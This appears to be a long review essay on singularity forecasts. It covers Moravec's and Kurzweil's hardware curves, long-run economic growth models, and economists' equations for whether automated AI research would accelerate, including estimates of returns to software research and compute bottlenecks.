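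Whether Vinge's prediction succeeds will depend on what counts as a singularity. In 2007 he spoke of creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, and by October 2026 nobody had shown that any AI system did so. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", but he described it as part of one continuing exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is almost the opposite of what Vinge meant.

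Vinge's reasoning has held up better than his thirty-year date. Hardware kept improving through the early 2000s. He had worried most that software would not make use of it, but it eventually did, because researchers stopped writing most of the rules by hand and trained neural networks on large amounts of data. He seems to have been wrong that amplifying people would be the easier route. The systems now closest to his description are separate machines, although millions of people use them to amplify their own work.

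### Moravec's threshold

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had supplied the hardware estimate that most participants in the 1992 workshop accepted. His method is to estimate how much computing power would match a brain, plot how much a fixed sum buys each year, and find the year when the curve reaches the estimate.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, because engineers had written programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second.

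Moravec checked his estimate of the human brain's computing power against the chess computer Deep Blue, which had just beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with about one-thirtieth of that power. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only one-thirtieth efficient at chess, which would make the figures agree. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, so Deep Blue's victory is consistent with his estimate but gives it little support.

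Moravec traced the growth of computing power by collecting the prices and speeds of computers back to 1900. Computing power had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He predicted that a home computer would reach 100 trillion instructions a second before 2030.

By Moravec's account, $1,000 bought a million instructions a second in 1990. Reaching 100 trillion requires a 100-millionfold increase, or about 26.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 18 months, that takes 40 years, until 2030. A threshold ten times higher adds 3.3 doublings, which delays the date by only five years. The table gives the results for other thresholds and doubling times, including a higher threshold from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil.

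| Instructions per second needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 2013 | 2025 | 2037 |
| 100 trillion (Moravec) | 2017 | 2030 | 2043 |
| 1,000 trillion | 2020 | 2035 | 2050 |
| 20,000 trillion (Kurzweil) | 2024 | 2041 | 2058 |

Nobody knows how much computing the brain does, as critics of these forecasts often point out, but on an exponential curve this uncertainty matters less than one might expect. A tenfold error shifts the predicted date by three to seven years, whereas changing the doubling time from one year to two moves Moravec's date by 26 years. A millionfold error, which the more pessimistic people at the 1992 workshop would not have ruled out, would still shift it by 30 years at 18 months per doubling.

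The forecast date depends as much on the assumed price of the machine as on the computing power required. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how his own forecasts changed. In 1974 he put the brain at one trillion operations a second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, but no such project came. By the mid-1980s he had raised his estimate to 10 trillion, which he expected in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it to 100 trillion, in a $1,000 computer by about 2030. At 18 months per doubling, the hundredfold rise in his estimate of the computing power required accounts for only about ten years of the delay since 1974, while the fall in the price he allowed, from billions of dollars to $1,000, accounts for more than thirty.

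He chose $1,000 because he thought nobody would spend $20 million on a machine to do what any human can do. But he also predicted that large computers would train a program once and that manufacturers would copy the result into many cheaper machines. If one training run can supply millions of users, a company can afford a far more expensive computer for that run. AI companies now work roughly this way, which weakens his reason for waiting until a brain's worth of computing cost $1,000.

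Computers also reached a speed threshold without becoming intelligent. By the early 2000s, several supercomputers exceeded the 10 trillion operations a second that Moravec had once thought sufficient. He noted that robotics researchers could not use them. This may be a fair excuse, but in making it he also concedes that the curve predicts when a fast enough computer will exist, not when a machine will be intelligent.

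### Kurzweil's law

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treated Moravec's curve for computers as one instance of a law covering all evolution, from the first cells to the World Wide Web. He argued that the methods produced at each stage of evolution help create those of the next, so progress speeds up. He also argued that successful methods attract more resources, which increases the rate of acceleration.

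Kurzweil's evidence on computing came from 49 twentieth-century machines. The speed that $1,000 would buy had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. In an interview titled *The Singularity*, he put the brain at 20 million billion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. *Ray Kurzweil* (2004), a post on the blog A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way, repeats his essay's predictions that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain in 2023 and of the whole human race in 2049. The 2023 date is close to the 2024 in the table, which assumes a doubling every year. Moravec's doubling time of 18 months would have moved the table's date to 2041.

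The hardware has come closer to Moravec's forecast. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 at about $1,600, can do roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That almost reaches Moravec's threshold, though a graphics card is more specialised than the computers he had in mind. Kurzweil's threshold is over 200 times what the card can do.

Kurzweil has repeatedly said that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and he dates the singularity to 2045, when he expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. *The Coming Technological Singularity* gives no exact year, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that Kurzweil presents the event as inevitable, which Vinge's lectures do not. Unlike Vinge, Kurzweil thinks we can make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, and he expects civilisation to remain human.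 His singularity is a very steep part of a curve that has been rising for billions of years, whereas Good and Vinge expected a break caused by a new kind of mind.

Kurzweil also measured overall progress by the time between major changes in technology. He thought its rate was doubling every decade, and he concluded that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. A steady doubling each decade gives about 15,000, so his arithmetic is roughly right. But a "year of progress" is harder to measure than instructions per second, because it depends on which events the forecaster chooses to count.

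### The forecasters' reply

Technology forecasters answered Vinge in their own journal, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had published *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* there in 2002. He gathered thirteen lists of turning points since the Big Bang and used the shrinking gaps between equally important ones to measure how fast complexity was growing. An exponential curve and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off, could both describe the data. Modis preferred the logistic curve, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would now decline.

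Kurzweil used Modis's milestones in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to support the opposite conclusion. Modis reviewed the book for the journal in 2006 under the title *The Singularity Myth*.

Two experts could read the same data so differently because the early part of a logistic curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. When a logistic has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 1 percent higher. At 10 percent of the ceiling it is 11 percent higher, and it isn't double until the halfway point. Computers of the same year and price vary in speed by more than a factor of two. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the early part of the curve how high the ceiling is, or whether one is near.

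This weakens Modis's forecast as well as Kurzweil's. Modis's fit oddly implied that we live about halfway through the lifetime of the universe, and lists of milestones are weak evidence for such a claim. The lists may also exaggerate the acceleration, because people remember recent events in more detail. Someone writing in 2001 includes the World Wide Web, while someone writing in 3001 might include it in a single entry for electronics. The gaps between milestones would then shrink towards the present in any century, whether or not progress had sped up.

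Kurzweil had already answered the argument from S-curves in 2001. He agreed that every technology runs out of potential, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But integrated circuits were the fifth technology to keep the curve rising, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and each had taken over as the one before it slowed. He repeated the point in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), where he said that computing per dollar had grown a billionfold since his student days and would do so again within 25 years. The history shows that the trend need not end when one technology does. But four such transitions are weak evidence for a law, and a series of S-curves can also level off.

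The journal returned to the subject in 2011 with *How Many Singularities Are Near and How Will They Disrupt Human History?*, by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas. The plural is apt, because forecasters had by then used the word for several different things. Kurzweil's singularity rests on exponential growth, which never becomes infinite in a finite time, so it is not a mathematical singularity. He wrote that growth rates would stay finite and that the break would only appear abrupt to people living through it. Since no point on the curve marks the singularity, he had to set his date of 2045 by deciding how much machine intelligence would be enough to count.

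Engineers outside forecasting were often sceptical too. In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity, for which it asked well-known technologists for their opinions. Gordon Moore, whose law Kurzweil had built on, doubted that it would happen, at least for a long time. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to believe in it. Jeff Hawkins, who had founded the company that made the PalmPilot, argued that computers would eventually reach a limit on their size and speed, and that self-improvement would only get them there somewhat sooner. The editors chose whom to ask, so the report doesn't show what most engineers thought.

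Fortune reported that Kurzweil usually answers doubting scientists by saying they are "stuck in the intuitive linear view" and assume that progress will continue at its present pace. Many people probably do make that mistake, but Hawkins didn't, since he accepted that better computers would speed up their own improvement. He disagreed with Kurzweil about where the improvement would stop. Fitting a curve to past computers can't settle that, or show how strongly machines that do research would speed up further research. Moravec later tried to capture that feedback in equations, as economists have done since.

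## What the long record of economic growth suggests

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. For most of the history of farming, a doubling took many centuries, and before farming it may have taken more than 200,000 years. Some argue that because growth has sped up enormously before, it could do so again, and that machine intelligence might be the cause. This evidence concerns what people produce, whereas Moravec's and Kurzweil's curves concern computer speed. But the figures for early periods are rough estimates, because no one kept economic records as far back as 5000 BC.

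People who have fitted equations to the record disagree about its shape. Some see a few long periods of steady growth separated by jumps, while others see a single curve that has steepened throughout.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist who had pressed Vinge about timing, worked out the case for jumps in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised several times in 2000. He fitted a few exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years, mostly from the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998). Each curve represents a "mode" of growth with its own constant doubling time. A new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and eventually outgrows the rest. Farming populations, for example, seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before they outnumbered the foragers.

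Hanson first added four exponentials together. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious meaning and seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry. He therefore tried three curves with an extra parameter for how abruptly each takes over from the last, and he preferred this version.

| Doubling time of world output | Sum of four exponentials | Hanson's preferred fit |
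|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed transition | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

He estimated how fast the next growth mode would be by assuming that the jump to it would resemble earlier ones. In his preferred fit, farming grew about 246 times faster than foraging, and industry about 144 times faster than farming. He also compared foraging with the growth of the largest animal brains before human history, which doubled in size every 34 million years. Foraging grew about 150 times faster than that. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these ratios gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

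The close agreement is misleading because it depends on the choice of curves. The same method applied to the sum of four exponentials gives anything from about three weeks to four years. Hanson gave a range of one month to four years in a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, he writes that the evidence only "weakly" suggests a doubling time of days.

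World output has also never doubled in as little as 6.3 years, the doubling time Hanson gives for industry. His preferred fit treats the present as the middle of a slow transition, with industry overtaking the older mode in 2020. By then output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years, but the latest doubling took 19. If we use 19 years instead of 6.3, industry has grown a little under fifty times faster than farming, and another jump of that size would make output double about every five months. That would still be extremely fast, but about ten times slower than Hanson's figure for the next mode.

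Hanson concluded that his models were less reliable about timing than about growth rates. To estimate when the next mode of growth would arrive, he supposed that output grows by a similar factor in each mode. Foraging had lasted for 8.9 doublings of output and farming for 7.6, while industry had already produced more than nine. By this method, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates from 1963 to 2162. Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data ending in 1900. His preferred model forecast that output would rise 22-fold in the twentieth century, when it actually rose 37-fold, mainly because it put the takeover by industry forty years too late. The model with four exponentials was much closer, forecasting a 35-fold rise.

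### One accelerating curve

On the rival reading, growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger, rather than moving through separate modes. If output doubles in 1,000 years, then in 500, then in 250, and so on, it reaches 1,024 times its original level after ten doublings and 1,998 years. The remaining doublings, infinitely many of them, all fit into the next two years. This is hyperbolic growth, and it occurs when an economy twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate.

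Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They argued that crowding slows growth in most species because individuals compete for food, but that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming its surroundings. Their formula for world population is very nearly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. It gives about 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion. Under the formula, the population doubles each time half the remaining years pass.

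They put the day of infinite population at Friday 13 November 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), a piece from the university's alumni association, says 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday and calls the formula tongue-in-cheek. Von Foerster's article does joke that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but will be "squeezed to death". It also had the serious purpose of getting governments to think about limiting births.

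The formula worked well for decades. The mathematician Brad Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the world's population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, about halfway to the predicted doomsday. But the population growth rate had already peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and it has since halved. For early October 2026, five weeks before doomsday, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, but the world has a little over eight billion. The curve had matched two thousand years of population estimates to within about 7 percent, but that did not guarantee it would match the next seventy years.

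### Kremer's people and ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) offered an economic reason for the acceleration. Inventing something takes the same effort however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing a technology, then twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and technology will improve twice as fast. Kremer combined this with Malthus's view that technology limits population, so that for most of history better technology led to larger populations instead of higher incomes. Population then grows as fast as technology allows, and a larger population improves technology faster, so the growth rate of population rises in proportion to its size.

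Kremer's figures roughly fit this. In the year 1, the world had 170 million people and its population was growing at about 0.06 percent a year. By 1700 it had 610 million and the rate was 0.33 percent, and by 1960 it had 3 billion and the rate was 2 percent. Growth stopped or reversed for long periods, including during the Mongol invasions and the Black Death.

An obvious objection is that China and India have not been the most inventive countries per head. Kremer replied that ideas cross borders, so the number of people who can share them matters more than the population of any one country, and that poverty may make research less productive. In a separate test, he compared societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those that started with more people later had faster growth in both technology and population. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on fitting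 a curve to world totals, though there are few such societies to compare.

After 1960 the growth rate stopped rising with population. Kremer's fuller model allows for this, because in it incomes rise once technology improves faster than population can grow, and people with high incomes have fewer children. New ideas then no longer lead to more people, so the feedback weakens.

### Roodman's simulated histories

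Output per person kept growing after population growth slowed, so a curve for the whole economy might have continued to fit after the curve for population stopped fitting. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, tested this in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) and explained the results more simply in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He assumed that the growth rate is proportional to output raised to some power, B. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is one, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate, as in the example above. From data going back to 10,000 BC, he estimated B at 0.55, which means each doubling takes about a third less time than the last. With any B above zero, output in the model still reaches infinity in a finite time.

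Roodman also allowed for luck. A plague or an early invention affects everything after it, so he added random shocks at every moment and ran the model thousands of times. In one simulated history output became infinite before 3000 BC, while in others it had not done so by AD 5000. When the simulations started from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>.

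That tiny probability holds only if the equation is right. Roodman's ranges cover random events and imprecise parameter estimates, but not the chance that the model's structure is wrong. Even within the model, other choices of data moved the median date to 2041 or 2060. The latest doubling took 19 years, and if each later one takes a third less time than the one before, the date is again about 2060. The 2047 date therefore depends on growth returning to the faster pace that the curve implies for an economy of today's size.

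He then tested the model by fitting it only to data from before a given year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. The model underestimated growth in the nineteenth century. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. Three such results in a row suggest that the industrial revolution was a real break rather than a random fluctuation around a smooth trend. Since 1990, the model has repeatedly overestimated growth.

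Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. He points out that the time inventions take to spread is enough to prevent it, and that the best model of the past may not be the best model of the future. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the model's explosion turned into a collapse. He reads the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might spike or plunge. He thinks AI is the most plausible route to a spike, but this is his judgement about technology rather than a finding of the model, which contains only past output.

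### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so estimates of early world output are mostly estimates of population multiplied by a fixed income per person. Roodman's series begins with 4 million people living on $400 a year each. The historians whose population figures he and Kremer both used jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." Roodman adopted an error range for population of 100 percent in 10,000 BC, 75 percent in the year 1 and 25 percent in 1700.

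Hanson's estimates for the foraging mode rest on even less evidence. He started with about ten thousand people two million years ago, a figure that geneticists had inferred from living humans. As Roodman notes, this figure refers to the breeding population from which we descend, which may have been much smaller than the number of people alive. Hanson's other very early figure, half a million people, appears to come from an arithmetical slip, because the area and density used to calculate it multiply to 9.65 million. His doubling time of 224,000 years is therefore little better than a guess, and so is the claim that growth was about 250 times faster under farming.

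The researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the ancient data, including newer archaeological estimates, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. The best-grounded datasets he found were, if anything, slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. He also thought Kremer's model overstated how much premodern growth came from innovation. He concluded that growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but that a single transition explains this at least as well as a trend thousands of years old.

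Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed in the comments that the population figures from the year 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. If the figure for the year 1 were off by a factor of 1.5, the apparent acceleration could disappear. But he denied that discarding these figures favours jumps. The data since 1500 are better, and a series of three exponentials fits the rise in growth over that period badly, even though it has more numbers to adjust than a hyperbola and so ought to fit better. The difference in adjustable numbers also weakens one of Hanson's results. His preferred fit had an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, but it had eight numbers to adjust and a hyperbola has about three.

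Roodman objected in the same discussion that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in strict proportion to output, when any lasting tendency to rise with output would also make growth explode. He is right mathematically, but data too poor to establish the strict version can hardly establish the looser one. Roodman acknowledged that the data are so bad that elaborate statistics may offer no more insight than ordinary argument. He also thought it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of those episodes are over.

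Garfinkel's argument about the ancient world is the more convincing one. The reliable data cover only one great acceleration and the levelling-off that followed, which is too little to tell whether the acceleration was a jump or the steep part of a longer curve.

### Two centuries of steady growth

The best data are the hardest to reconcile with accelerating growth. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, a period that includes the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Growth in world output accelerated for much of that time, but partly because population growth was also accelerating and poorer countries were catching up, and neither can continue indefinitely.

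On Roodman's figures, output has doubled only about fifteen and a half times since 10,000 BC, and more than six of those doublings came after 1820. If growth depends on the size of the economy, the steady period since 1820 is a large part of the evidence, even though it covers only two centuries out of twelve thousand years.

Some economists doubt that growth is even exponential. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, so its percentage growth slowly falls. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reached the same conclusion and found that professional forecasts also fit the additive pattern. But over the longer history that Philippon studied, the yearly increase jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

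Roodman answers that economists have no good explanation for steady growth. Robert Solow's standard model produces it by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate, whatever the economy spends on research. If technology depends on investment, as it plainly does to some extent, the model usually explodes or decays. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, likewise observes that theories of steady exponential growth typically work only if spillovers between inventors have one exact strength, which detailed evidence does not support. This is a good reason not to treat steady growth as a law, but a much weaker reason to expect acceleration, because growth could also slow down.

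### When, and by what cause

The record supports the claim that growth rates can change greatly. The change around the industrial revolution is beyond serious doubt. The size of the change that came with farming is less certain, but in Kremer's figures, population grew by under 0.005 percent a year before 5000 BC and roughly ten times as fast afterwards. A forecaster who rules out another large change because growth has been steady for two centuries is ignoring these earlier changes.

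The estimated date of the next jump in growth depends on how we count. Two jumps in 12,000 years suggest a chance of about 2 percent in any one century. Hanson counted doublings of output instead, because a new mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. On that count the next jump is overdue, but two jumps are too few to show whether he was right. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent slow growth. Roodman, more modestly, thinks that giving even a little weight to the accelerating model should raise a forecaster's odds of extreme outcomes.

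We can learn even less from the record about causes. Neither farming nor industry began with machines that improve machines. Hanson noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, long before the economy grew that fast, and he tentatively suggested that organised science drove the industrial mode. A future mode might likewise be visible early as something small that grows unusually fast, and computer hardware is an obvious candidate. But Hanson also observed that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy limits them, so rapid growth in one sector is not enough to confirm that a new mode is coming.

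Kremer's mechanism provides the best link between this history and AI. The blog post *1960* (Scott Alexander, 2019) argued that economic growth stopped accelerating when population growth slowed, because economic gains no longer produced more researchers at the same pace. AI might restore the connection by letting people turn money into researchers directly. The effect on growth would then depend on how much progress the additional researchers could make as ideas became harder to find, which we can't infer for machines from the history of human populations.

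## When automated research speeds itself up in growth models

More researchers make more discoveries, but the remaining discoveries get harder to make. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones combined these effects in an equation that gives an exact condition for progress to keep speeding up. He was describing human research, but forecasters have since applied the equation to research by machines.

### The condition for acceleration

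Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how many equally capable AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. If better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many, S has doubled. Let R be research effort, such as the number of researchers at work. Then:

growth rate of S = c × R<sup>λ</sup> × S<sup>−β</sup>

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If β is 1, doubling S halves the growth rate unless research effort rises.

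With a fixed number of human researchers, growth speeds up only if β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the opposite has happened in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more research.

If AI does all the research on a constant stock of chips, however, R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S<sup>λ−β</sup>, so it rises over time only when λ is greater than β. Economists usually state this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 in the same cases.)

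The ratio r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If software has been growing at a steady rate, r is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate r from past data.

The table shows two cases in which the first doubling of S takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before, which is 0.71 times in the first case and 1.41 times in the second.

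| | λ = 1, β = 0.5 (r = 2) | λ = 0.5, β = 1 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3 months | 4 years |
| Tenth doubling | 16 days | 23 years |
| First ten doublings together | 40 months | 75 years |
| All doublings together | 41 months | no limit |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. Both cases start at the same pace, but one completes ten doublings in under three and a half years, while the other takes a lifetime. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Good's argument does not rule out the slower case.

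Computer scientists replaced human researchers with machines in such equations before economists did. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 calculation, in which computing speed doubles infinitely many times in four years, is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before because Solomonoff assumed that discoveries never get harder.

Hans Moravec asked how far he could weaken Solomonoff's assumption. In his model, as Ord describes it, each generation of machines designs the next, and faster machines finish sooner. Suppose the first generation takes two years. If speed rises in proportion to the generation number, a thousand generations take 15 years, a million take 29, and the total grows without limit. If speed instead rises with the square of the generation number, infinitely many generations take only about 3.3 years in total. Moravec concluded that chips did not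 need to improve exponentially for the model to explode. Kurzweil preferred an equation that produces extremely fast growth without reaching infinity, because he could not see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge.

### Before infinity

In the first case in the table, the twentieth doubling would take 12 hours and the thirtieth 23 minutes. Training a large model currently takes months. In the equation, improvement is continuous, but an AI company has to design, train and deploy a model before using it to help develop the next one.

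Ord calls the time needed for one trip around this loop the "generation time". He shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough. Larger improvements in each generation can't make up for a minimum generation time. Some loops can take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the program that manages its work, but he expects gains from that alone to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Others take decades, such as inventing a successor to today's chip-making machines.

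A minimum generation time matters less in practice than one might expect. If each generation in the first case doubles S and none can take less than three months, the first five doublings are unaffected. After that, software improves 16-fold every year instead of reaching infinity in a finite time, and the thousandfold improvement takes 49 months instead of 40. Showing that growth cannot become infinite therefore does little to refute an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense, in which years of progress happen in months.

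Ord thinks growth might rise from the pace human researchers can sustain to a much faster machine pace, stay there for a while and then level off. He also warns against drawing strong conclusions from early data. If monthly growth in some measure of intelligence rose from 10 percent to 20 and then 30, economists' usual equation would suggest that the measure was heading for infinity, but other equations fit the same numbers without ever reaching it.

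There must also be some limit to how good software can become on given hardware. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how far away that limit is by comparing machines with people. They put a person's lifetime of learning at about 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and assumed that the first AI able to automate AI research would take 10<sup>28</sup> to train. On those figures, training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Human learning is itself far from ideal, because people live too briefly to see much data and spend most of their time on things unrelated to their profession. Davidson and Houlden concluded that software could improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten after AI research is fully automated, though they admitted that much of this was guesswork. In their model, r falls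 steadily as software approaches the limit.

S measures efficiency, which is easier to define than intelligence. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". He considers it a lower bound in one respect, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current kinds of AI good at everything, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

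### Estimates of r

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho measured r for several kinds of software in 2024. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls their work the most detailed study so far. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises the results. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.)

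Their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its play. The researchers converted those improvements into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the data do not rule out acceleration.

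They also studied image recognition, reinforcement learning and two kinds of software for solving mathematical problems. For each, they had a single average rate of improvement to compare with the number of people publishing in the field. The central estimates were all above 1, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result and considers the evidence too weak to show that software progress alone could accelerate without limit.

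Software still looks far more favourable than the economy in general. Earlier economists estimated r at about 0.32 for the United States as a whole, and Epoch AI's version of the calculation gives 0.25. At 0.25, doubling the stock of ideas takes 16 times as much cumulative research. If AI research behaves like research in general, automating it should therefore produce a burst of progress that soon slows down.

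Davidson and Daniel Eth had argued earlier in 2025 that returns to software research might be high enough for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden started from the estimate for image recognition and adjusted it for the ways that field differs from automated AI research.

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
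| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick easy improvements on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI research is fully automated | 1.2 |

The final estimate of 1.2 is above the threshold of 1, but the adjustments are much larger than that gap. The first adjustment doubles the estimate, a factor between the 1.7 from toy experiments and the 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Applying the same adjustments to the chess estimate would give about 0.7, though not all of them suit a chess program. Davidson and Houlden allow for values from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress would initially accelerate at about 60 percent.

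Their forecast changes little whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1. Under their central assumptions, each doubling at first takes about 3 percent less time than the last, and r drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit. Most of the speed comes from an initial jump. They imagine replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, and they estimate that software would then improve about eight times as fast as before. If that pace held for a year without rising further, it would produce eight years of software progress. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to additional chips, so that equals four years of overall AI progress.

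They conclude that if AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would. They assume that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons, and that the stock of chips doesn't grow, which makes the forecast more cautious. A jump of this size would roughly meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, even if r were just under 1. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that such a burst would improve algorithms by more than a factor of ten.

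### The shortage of chips for experiments

AI researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and this takes chips. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. An AI system that generates ideas very quickly may still have to wait for the chips to test them.

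Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally at the start, and automation then provides 900 times as much thinking with no more chips. If the elasticity is 1, research input rises 30-fold. If it is 0.5, research input can never more than double, however much thinking is added. If it is zero, so that every idea needs a fixed amount of computing, the extra thinking adds nothing. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1. After allowing for researchers who get in each other's way, they calculate a 15-fold speed-up from the 900-fold increase. They lower this to eightfold because less capable AI systems will already have made the easy improvements.

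In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how leading AI companies adjusted their spending as the price of computing changed relative to researchers' pay. If thinking and chips are good substitutes, companies should have shifted strongly towards whichever became cheaper. The results suggest that thinking can replace chips if small experiments remain informative as models grow, but that the two are needed together if experiments must be nearly as large as the latest model. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

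Those who expect an acceleration reply that researchers would use chips far better if thinking were abundant. They could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully, catch mistakes before a run starts and stop unpromising runs early. The AI 2027 team asked AI researchers how much slower they would work with a tenth of the computing power, and the typical answer was about 40 percent, a small slowdown for so large a cut. Davidson and Houlden also argue that software has kept improving despite this same bottleneck. The stock of chips has grown enormously, but so has the size of the largest models, so companies can't run many more full-sized experiments than before.

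Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, two writers on AI forecasting, suggested considering the opposite case, in which a leading company has a thirtieth of its researchers and each thinks thirty times more slowly. If its progress would fall a great deal, then thinking must matter a great deal, and a large increase in it ought to help. This argument is less persuasive than it first appears, because a firm that loses nearly all its staff can no longer use its chips properly, while a firm with plenty of staff may already be using them about as well as it can.

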